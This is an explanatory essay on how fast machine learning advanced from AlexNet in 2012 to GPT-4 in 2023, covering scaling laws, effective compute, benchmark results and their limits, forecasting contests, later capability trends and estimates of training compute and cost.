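# How fast machine learning advanced from AlexNet to GPT-4, and what that pace says about the speed of research

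## The decade from AlexNet to GPT-4 and the terms used to measure it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In autumn 2012, a program named AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. On 14 March 2023, the company OpenAI released GPT-4, which writes prose and computer code and passes professional exams. Forecasters and AI researchers now use the period between the two events, about ten and a half years, as a yardstick for how fast a research field can move.

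Anyone who uses it that way needs to know how far the field advanced and whether more computing power, better methods or better data drove the advance. They also need to know whether the pace carries over to other cases, such as other periods, other research programmes, or research that AI systems themselves carry out. Published answers about what drove the advance differ by orders of magnitude, partly because different papers use the same words in different senses.

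### The systems and their dates

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for the 2012 round of the ImageNet contest, in which programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in the journal version of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. They expected faster cards and bigger datasets to be enough to improve the result.

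GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI did not publish its size or design. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) puts its training at an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25) arithmetic operations. The best language models of 2012 struggled to form coherent sentences, according to MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), while GPT-4 outperforms most students on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

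Six systems mark the way between the two:

- December 2015: Microsoft researchers published ResNet, an image-recognition network with up to 152 layers, where AlexNet had eight.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- June 2017: Google researchers published the Transformer, a network design for translation that soon spread to nearly all work with text.
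- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model on the Transformer design.
- May 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3, a model on much the same plan and over a hundred times larger.
- March 2022: DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed larger rivals because it had learned from more text.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a signal on to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million of them. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers faces or whole objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The network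 learns these features in training rather than having them programmed in.

Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle many times. The network receives a batch of examples (128 photographs in AlexNet's case) and makes its guesses. A formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the guesses are better. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimiser moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

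A language model's guess is a list of probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is 1.39. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of one half and to zero at certainty. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 4, 2 and 1 in these cases.

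Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model once. For a language model, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. In the period up to GPT-4, most of the compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training refers to the later stages, which prepare the model for use, for example as an assistant that follows instructions.

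A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of training compute, model size or amount of data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Chinchilla's developers published:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited amount of data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. Because α and β are well below 1, reducing these errors takes large increases in model size and data. With an α of 0.3, a tenfold larger model halves the second term, and halving it again takes another factor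 of ten. Two equal drops in loss can therefore require very different amounts of compute, which is why researchers prefer to measure progress in multiples of compute.

### Four architectures

A network's architecture is how its neurons are connected. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a kind that slides small sets of weights across the whole image, so that once it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere else. Convolutional networks need far fewer connections than networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes them easier to train.

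Before the Transformer, the usual choice for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Learned gates control what it erases, what it adds and what it passes on. Everything relevant from earlier in the text has to fit into that memory, and each step has to wait for the one before, which makes poor use of hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once.

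The Transformer replaces the running memory with a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant the other tokens in view are and draws most on the relevant ones. A pronoun can therefore connect directly to a name several sentences back. During training, the network processes all positions of a text in parallel.

In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several parallel sub-networks, and a small "router" sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters for the same number of FLOP per token. A model in which every token passes through all the weights is called "dense".

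### Compute, methods and data

Henshall names compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay by Anson Ho, uses "software progress" to mean anything that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress". Ho has used the phrase that way himself but now thinks it is probably a misnomer, and Beren Millidge also objects to it in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part of software progress that comes from better methods, meaning the architecture, the optimiser and the rest of the training recipe.

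Methods can improve without a new architecture. A scaling law from 2020 favoured spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Chinchilla's developers later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change alone cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

Data is harder to classify. Training on more text takes more FLOP, so a larger dataset counts as more compute, while a cleaner dataset of the same size counts as software progress. Statistics on past models do not easily separate cleaner data from better methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell with their approach whether newer models needed less text because the text was better or because the methods used it better. Experiments can do more to separate the two. In *Pretraining progress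 is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, varying one while holding the other fixed, and found that changing the data produced the larger gain.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements of such different kinds need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call theirs the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

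1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach this better performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with half the compute, its gain is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. A developer who adopts the new method and also uses 10 times the compute therefore has 20 times the effective compute, and should reach the loss that the old method would reach with 20 times the compute.

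As software improves, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, and the halving time is how long it takes to fall by half. A halving time of 8 months means that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Similar halving times can describe different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and dismisses their agreement because two concern training models and the third concerns the cost of running them. Relating any such rate to the work behind it also requires the returns to research effort, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency.

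The size of a gain depends on the test used to measure it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises this as a puzzle about what "level of performance" means, and Davidson and colleagues collected figures that illustrate it. Further training a language model on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of about 5 on general science and engineering benchmarks, equivalent to using about five times the compute, and a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything.

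The example with the gain of 2 assumes that the method halves the compute needed for small and large models alike. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f is constant, the curve of loss against compute on logarithmic scales shifts to the left without changing shape. If f grows with C, the improvement is a scale-dependent innovation, which helps little with small models and a great deal with large ones. A single number for the gain is then meaningful only if the amount of compute is also given.

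### Why "the share due to compute" needs a definition

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so its growth has no natural division between the two. Suppose training compute rises 10-fold and better methods bring a gain of 2, so that effective compute rises from 1 to 20, an increase of 19. If the extra compute comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 10 and accounts for 9 of the 19, or 47%. If the better methods come first, they raise the total from 1 to 2, and compute accounts for the remaining 18, or 95%. The average over both orders, 71%, is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint result among contributors. Taking logarithms instead turns the product into a sum and gives compute a share of 77%.

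Ho and colleagues estimate compute's share of progress in two ways. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold and software progress was worth another factor of 22,000, so they attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to compute itself (the two factors give 58% on a logarithmic scale). They also use Shapley values to attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in the models' predictions to scaling, which includes training on more text as well as using more compute. Neither figure corrects the other, because the first is a share of the growth in effective compute and the second is a share of the improvement in performance.

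Scale-dependent innovations add a further difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate it with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, with nothing new invented after the first model. The models' gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2. The growth against the LSTM requires both the rising compute and an architecture that makes better use of it, so how much of it to credit to compute is a matter of convention.

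## Benchmark results and the forecasts made about them

Test results are the most direct record of progress in machine learning. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a common scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems from different groups and years. No major benchmark lasted from AlexNet to GPT-4. Systems went from poor to near-perfect scores within a few years, and researchers then wrote harder tests, so the decade's record consists of several short series of scores on different tests.

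### ImageNet from 2012 to 2017

The benchmark results for the first half of the decade come from the ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists the winners' top-5 errors up to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds the figure for 2015, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) gives the error of SENet, the last winner before the organisers retired the classification contest.

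| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet's error was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's data. The better-known figure of 15.3% comes from a version also trained on extra images from the wider ImageNet collection. From 16.4%, the error fell by a factor of about seven in the five years to SENet, or roughly a third a year. AlexNet brought the largest drop in percentage points (9.4), but the largest proportional drop was 47% in 2015, compared with 43% in 2014 and 36% in 2012.

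The human error rate usually cited for this test, 5.1%, comes from a single person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in a list of 1,000. People also had trouble with fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 or more breeds of dog, while GoogLeNet had more trouble with small objects and colour-filtered photographs. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first error rate below 5.1%, but added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

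The last few points on the curve also depend on how the entrants used their networks. For SENet's 2.25%, the team combined the answers of several networks, each run on several crops and sizes of the same photograph. One of those networks, run once on each image of a different test set, had an error of 4.47%. Error rates were also approaching the limit of what the test could measure. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, and many photographs showed several of the listed objects with nothing to indicate which one counted.

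### Language models, from perplexity to professional exams

For much of the decade, researchers tracked language models by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain in its predictions as a choice among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals reported a perplexity of 78.4 for a large LSTM in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014). GPT-2 reached 35.8 in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in 2020, according to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

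The three figures do not measure quite the same thing. The LSTM was trained on about a million words of the Penn Treebank itself, whereas the GPT models were trained on a vast amount of other text and only tested on the Penn Treebank. The series does not include GPT-4 because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a loss only for the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot compare it with other results.

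By then, most attention had moved to tests of knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had such figures and an educated guess where they had none. The main scores up to GPT-4 are these:

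| Published | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |

In two and a half years, the best language models went from 29% to 95% of the way between guessing and the estimated expert level. GPT-4 was also well ahead of earlier models. The best earlier result that OpenAI cites is a score of 75.2%, from a Google model with extra training on instructions.

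OpenAI also gave GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a set of exams written for people. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the estimated rank among human candidates rose from the 40th to the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and from about the 32nd to the 99th in a national biology olympiad. The mark on the Advanced Placement (AP) calculus exam for high-school students rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Other results barely changed. Both models ranked at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. Both got 2 out of 5 in the two AP English exams. In one school mathematics contest, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from users. These reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time, which is a clear improvement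 but a less dramatic one than the best exam results suggest.

### The bar exam percentile

The most widely quoted result was GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, compared with 213 and the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no official source for the 90th percentile, since the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure roughly matches an unofficial chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

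Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

The range in the last row reflects a difference between his table and his abstract. For the two lower rows he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, so these figures are estimates too. The researchers who first ran the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

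The dispute is mainly about whom to compare GPT-4 with, which does not affect the rise in the exam score from 213 to 298. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but questioned how the original team had graded the essays, which contributed the other 140 points. He calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap. He adds that a model trained on so much legal text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open, so a rank among human candidates may overstate its ability as a lawyer.

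### Why no single curve runs from 2012 to 2023

A benchmark can register progress only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a simple formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α measures how quickly the score responds to capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C equals D. Suppose α is 1 and a model's capability rises by one unit. Its score rises from 2% to 5% if it started four units below the benchmark's difficulty, from 50% to 73% if it started level with it, and from 95% to 98% if it started three units above. The same improvement in capability can therefore look small or large, depending on how difficult the benchmark is for the model.

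MMLU shows the lower end of this curve. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. On easier tests, the same four models improved steadily with size. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, shows the upper end. The best models passed the human level on it within a year. Researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and models essentially reached the human level on that about a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that these tests were missing important parts of language understanding, since the same models remained well below people overall.

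Scores on different tests have no common unit, so a change of test breaks the series. The fall in ImageNet error from AlexNet's 16.4%, for example, cannot be converted into points on MMLU. The procedure also changes within a single test. In 2014 the ImageNet organisers created a separate track for entries that used outside data. On MMLU, GPT-3's prompt contained at most five worked examples, while GPT-2 first received extra training on similar questions. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers can also raise its score without any change to the model.

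Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, becomes a greater problem as models learn from more of the internet. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam with and without them and published the lower result. It discarded GPT-4's results on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, because parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so its score of 92.0% is hard to compare with earlier scores. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it left out the perplexity tests based on Wikipedia because the training data contained the articles. These checks catch copied questions more easily than paraphrased ones, and outsiders cannot repeat them without the training data.

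On separate benchmarks for photographs, short language tasks and academic questions, systems went from well below a human reference score to near or above it within one to five years. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much faster or slower the field moved in 2022 than in 2013.

### Forecasts made at the time

Another way to judge the pace is whether experts predicted it. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed several hundred machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The aggregate forecast was that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027, and would write a bestselling book by 2049.

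GPT-4 arrived three years before the survey's forecast date for essays, but whether it met the milestone is open to argument. It got the top mark on the AP exam in US history, which includes essays, but 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams. Milestones worded in plain language leave room for this kind of disagreement, and the other three were also open to argument in March 2023. The survey is therefore at most weak evidence that progress was faster than expected in 2016.

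Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, which he describes in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. The best known of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the model has to produce the answer itself. The best score on MATH when the contest started was 6.9%.

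| Benchmark and date | Forecast in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and both results for 2022 fell in the far tails. Gopher scored 60% on MMLU in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the average forecaster that September had expected this level between June 2022 and June 2023. Three months after Gopher, Chinchilla exceeded the forecast for June 2023, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes.

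Steinhardt considers whether the forecasters were just unskilled. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought a wider one might have brought the MMLU result within his 90% interval, but almost certainly not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without this limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had found the contest's forecast of a MATH score just over 50% by 2025 surprisingly high.

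Researchers close to the tests underestimated progress as well. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", but GPT-4 came within 3.4 points of their expert level two and a half years later. Gopher's developers suggested that its small gains in mathematical reasoning might point to a limitation of large language models. Half a year later, Google's Minerva, a language model with further training on mathematical text, scored a record 50.3% on MATH. Bommarito and Katz (2022), however, tested GPT-3.5 in December 2022 for *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* and correctly expected a language model to pass the multiple-choice section soon, which GPT-4 did within three months.

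In the second year of the contest, the best forecasters did much better. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The record on MATH rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU progress, with a July 2022 median forecast of 72.5%.

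Steinhardt also looked at a forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) predicted scores for 2024 and 2030. He judged the experts' predictions to be better, though he had to use Metaculus' newer forecast as a stand-in for the 2024 results. In the first round, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had apparently missed Minerva, which reached 50.3% at about the same time.

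### What surprise shows about speed

A result can surprise forecasters because progress was fast or because their forecast was poor, as the two years of Steinhardt's contest show. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the record on MMLU rose by about 18 points, which is very fast for a test with a usable range of 65 points. This did not much surprise Steinhardt or Metaculus, because they had learned from the year before. Progress on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images was somewhat slower than the 2021 forecast, so the forecasters were not underestimating everything.

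The large error in the MATH forecast was also partly due to timing. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

The forecasters of 2021 also had little evidence. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and from GPT-3 without step-by-step prompting. Earlier benchmarks were a reason for more caution about low forecasts. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Because scores follow an S-shaped curve, jumps like this are likely once a model can solve some of a test's problems.

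Some of this progress was predictable inside a laboratory. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately forecast its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI knew how much compute it would use and what method, whereas the contestants had to guess what laboratories would build and when they would publish it. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Part of the surprise therefore came from secrecy, and the publication dates in the record lag behind the research.

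The contest shows that in 2021, well-informed outsiders with money at stake expected much slower progress on academic tests than followed, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about the pace at that time. The result cannot be converted into a rate of progress, and it is not evidence about 2012 to 2020, for which no comparable contest exists.

### Whether the pace held after GPT-4

Since 2023, researchers have had better tools for following progress across benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which placed model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The method relies on overlap between the benchmarks used for different models. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, the fit can place all three on the scale. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55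 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version with different units. GPT-4 scores 125.8 points in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 scores about 150, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 in Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Scores rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later found growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. By this measure, progress sped up about a year after GPT-4 and has since stayed near the higher rate.

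The index has its own weaknesses. It reduces a model's abilities to one number, which hides differences between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming test than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that involves images. The difficulty of the newest tests is also uncertain, because few models have scored well on them. Whether the index shows faster growth depends on its formula, since a differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

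The main obstacle to comparing recent progress with the decade from AlexNet to GPT-4 is that the index cannot be extended back to 2012. No benchmark in the collection has results for both modern language models and AlexNet or its successors, so the older models cannot be placed on the same scale. The index shows that the pace did not slow after GPT-4, but whether it is faster than the pace from AlexNet to GPT-4 remains unknown.

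METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. METR has since corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute used a stricter success rate of 80% and put the doubling time at a little over four months.

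The length of task that AI can complete depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents at the start of 2026 as reliable on some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, while METR's horizon for GPT-5 at a 50% success rate was already over three and a half hours. The trend depends less on this choice. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scores, which don't use task length, correlate closely with the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.85). By that relation, a gain of 0.55 units a year in the scores corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months.

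METR's tasks are now running out, just as those of ImageNet did. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore supports a faster pace up to early 2026 and cannot show what has happened since. Very hard tests have lasted no longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues counted Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult in their collection. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

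The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that Steinhardt reviewed, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts appear to be repeating the error forecasters made in 2021, despite having five more years of results to learn from.

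## The growth of training compute

No benchmark covers both AlexNet and GPT-4, but their training compute can be compared directly because both are measured in FLOPs. Compute is an input to training, so it doesn't measure what a model can do. For many models, the compute figure is an estimate because the developers never disclosed how much they used.

### How researchers estimate compute

Researchers mainly use two methods to estimate training compute. One multiplies the operations a network performs on each training example by the number of examples. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation in large runs is usually 30 to 50%, according to *Estimation*, the guide to the AI model database run by the research institute Epoch AI.

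OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis also known as *AI and Compute*, gives both calculations for AlexNet:

- **Counting operations:** One pass of an image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion FLOP. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes 4.5 billion FLOP per image. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of nearly 5 × 10^17 FLOP.
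- **Counting chip time:** Two graphics cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second ran for about five and a half days. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, this also comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Training compute can be estimated by counting a model's operations or from the GPU time used to train it. OpenAI estimated training compute for five systems both ways, and the two results never differed by more than about half.

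GPT-4 is much less certain. Without its size or the amount of text it learned from, outsiders cannot count operations and have to rely on leaks about the hardware. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous online summary, gives about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, 90 to 100 days and a utilisation of 32 to 36%. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

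25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The leaked figures imply a range of only 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25, so the main risk is that the leak is wrong. Epoch's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimates, for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction, here from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. In a separate list of large models, Epoch rates the same estimate one class more certain.

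Both ends of that interval look unlikely. At the lower end, GPT-4 would have used hardly more compute than Chinchilla (5.8 × 10^23 FLOP), which scored 19 points lower on MMLU. The upper end is above the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a later model from xAI.

### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Epoch's two estimates are enough to calculate the average pace:

1. Dividing 2.1 × 10^25 by 4.7 × 10^17 gives a total increase of about 45 million (40 million if both figures are rounded first).
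2. Epoch dates AlexNet to 30 September 2012, 10.45 years before GPT-4's release. The yearly factor is 45 million to the power 1/10.45, or about 5.4.
3. An increase of 45 million is 25.4 doublings. Spread over 125 months, that is one doubling every 4.9 months.

The yearly factor is much more certain than GPT-4's compute, because any error in the GPT-4 estimate is spread over ten years. If that estimate were wrong by the full factor of 31 in either direction, the yearly factor would still be between 3.9 and 7.5. For comparison, OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

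### Chips, run length and spending

The figures for chip time also show where the increase came from. The last column of the table divides it on a logarithmic scale.

| | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Increase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500× | 54% |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 197× | 30% |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 95 days | 17× | 16% |
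| Utilisation | 33% | 34% | 1.03× | under 1% |

More chips and longer runs account for 70% of the growth. Some of the gain in chip speed came from a change in number format. AlexNet's cards used 32-bit numbers, while the A100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which take less work per operation. Epoch counts both kinds of operation equally.

Researchers had to learn how to train one network on so many chips, because the chips must constantly exchange results. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. At that point, adding chips brought diminishing returns. Much larger batches of training examples, faster connections and specialised chips then allowed researchers to use more chips effectively.

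According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI divided GPT-4's layers into 15 consecutive groups and split the arithmetic within each group across eight chips. Each copy of the network therefore used 120 chips, leaving room for about 200 copies to work on different examples at the same time. Chip utilisation was still low, partly because failures repeatedly forced OpenAI to restart from a saved version.

Most of this growth required more spending. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but it remained usable afterwards. They consider such estimates of a run's cost accurate to within a factor of three or four. *GPT-4 Tokens* gives $63 million, assuming OpenAI rented each chip for about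 $1 an hour.

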